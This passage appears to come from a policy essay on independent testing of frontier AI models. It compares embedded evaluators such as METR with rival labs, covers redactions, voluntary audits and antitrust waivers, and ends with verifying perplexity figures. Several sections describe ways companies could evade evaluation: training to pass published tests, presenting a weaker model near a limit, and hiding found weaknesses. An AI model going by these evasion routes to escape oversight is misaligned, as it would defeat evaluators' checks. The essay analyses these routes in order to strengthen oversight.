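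Despite the promise about publication, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

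The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, much as escorts followed missile inspectors, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second rule would reduce leaks, but an evaluator who has seen only one company cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusual.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why they wanted these things. Two American nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They said OpenAI's feedback changed the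 report's emphasis and tone but, apart from redactions, removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that a fear of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators influenced what they redacted and how they worded the report.

That fear could soften a report even if the company never asked for a change. A rival developer would not have the same fear, since it can buy access to commercial models and does not need a reputation for tact.

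### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal measurements and forecasts and interviewed employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

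This finding drew partly on three unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. A competitor with API access would have seen only the public models.

In exchange for this access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR concedes in its summary, translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

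Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. Without the deleted text, outsiders cannot judge how many of the redactions served safety and how many served Anthropic's business.

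A rival's researchers would be among the people best able to interpret that text, but also those McCandlish most wanted to keep from reading it. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore severe here. Anthropic can let OpenAI question a finished model, but showing OpenAI how it trains the next one would reveal its research.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May 2026, METR (2026) told Anthropic that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew too much from a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR even deeper access three months later, but a less established evaluator might not be able to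 count on the same treatment.

### Auditors by the end of the year

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement with the White House on AI safety. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including checks by an outside firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. President Trump called the promises "morally binding". On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

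Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also leave each company to hire its own auditor, the arrangement under which factory auditors in Gujarat filed so many false readings. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That power would matter because without it a board could ignore an unwelcome report, as managers at Peach Bottom did with the nuclear industry's peer reviews.

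### Rivals and embedded evaluators compared

| | A rival testing through an API | An evaluator working inside |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Builds similar models and tests, but may lack practice with this one | Varies, and newcomers need time to learn the company's systems |
| Motive | Gains customers if it finds faults, but may fear retaliation | Wants to be accurate, but also to be invited back |
| Access | Commercial models | Can include unreleased models, training records and staff |
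| Secrecy | Learns a competitor's weaknesses and could copy its answers | Sees far more, but usually sells no competing model |
| Payment | Pays its own testers | May depend on the company's fees, or on donations and free access |
| Credibility | Praise is convincing; accusations look self-interested | Depends on who chose, paid and edited the evaluator |

A rival developer is more skilled and more independent of the host company than an embedded evaluator, but the embedded evaluator has more access. Access probably matters more for the gravest risks, because even a brilliant tester who never sees an unreleased model will miss what it does inside the company. A competent embedded evaluator can at least ask for the records.

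The companies could combine the two. OpenAI's staff could write difficult tests and give them to an evaluator at Anthropic, who would run them on unreleased models and report only the agreed results. OpenAI would contribute its skill and suspicion without learning how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic has already released some of its test materials, but a developer can train a model to pass a published test. The evaluator would therefore also need tests that Anthropic had not seen.

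### Competition law and sabotage

Competitors who meet to discuss their products risk breaking competition law, which forbids them from agreeing on prices or jointly holding back products. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Some officials and smaller companies objected that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Ehsan adds that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, without making anyone much safer.

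This objection applies more strongly to an agreement to delay new models, which restricts competition directly, than to an exchange of test results, which need not. OpenAI and Anthropic completed such an exchange in 2025 without a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption anyway, which would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. The companies could address the worry about newcomers by publishing their methods and letting smaller developers join, and regulators could forbid any discussion of prices or release dates.

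Sabotage is the harder problem. A company could exaggerate a rival's faults just before a product launch or a sale of shares. It could also hide a real weakness it had found and exploit it later. A related difficulty is legal liability, which Musk said "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned that it was dangerous. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody put such a warning in writing.

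Exaggeration is easier to expose in AI testing than at a missile base, because other people can repeat the test. If OpenAI reported that a Claude model gave dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts, and a neutral laboratory then got 3 in 100 with the same prompts and settings, OpenAI would have to explain a difference far too large to be chance. Anthropic would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model for the second test, since it could otherwise fix the fault first and make an honest report look false.

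Silence about a weakness is much harder to detect. A contract could require testers to report every serious fault to the host within a few days and forbid them to use it, but the host could seldom prove that they had known about it. Liability is a weaker objection, because a safety test is supposed to produce warnings that a company cannot safely ignore. As Ehsan notes, a company that volunteers for testing takes on this legal risk while its competitors avoid it. Requiring all of them to be tested would remove that disadvantage.

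### Checking a perplexity figure

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measurement that a rival might want to check. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, of 22 November, showed how well successive models predicted company code they had not seen. METR calculated from these data that prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's abilities, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as a possible yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate.

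Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, on geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Anthropic could not check OpenAI's figures with ordinary commercial access. It would need the exact probability the model assigned to each token of a chosen text. It would also need the base model, from before OpenAI trained it to hold conversations, and companies rarely sell that version of their best models.

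The two companies would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI will not want to give a competitor its private code, and a model trained on a passage will predict it too well. Each company could instead supply some recent, unpublished writing, and a neutral laboratory could add more.

Rival developers would also have to use the same units, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a per-token perplexity of 8, or 0.75 bits of uncertainty per character. Another splits the same passage into 200 tokens and has a per-token perplexity of 12, or about 0.72 bits per character. The second model predicts the text slightly better despite its higher perplexity.

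With those points settled, OpenAI could load the model onto a trusted cluster like the one Baker and colleagues suggest for rival states. Anthropic could bring the text, and only the score would leave the cluster. A zero-knowledge proof might eventually allow the same test without a shared building.

Neither method would show that OpenAI had brought its best model. If an agreement set a minimum perplexity, a company near the limit would have a reason to present a weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own use. An embedded evaluator with access to training records, or an auditor of the company's compute, would be more likely to notice the substitution than a rival who saw only the model on the cluster.

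Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A company could then keep its models' perplexity within the limit while they became much more capable.
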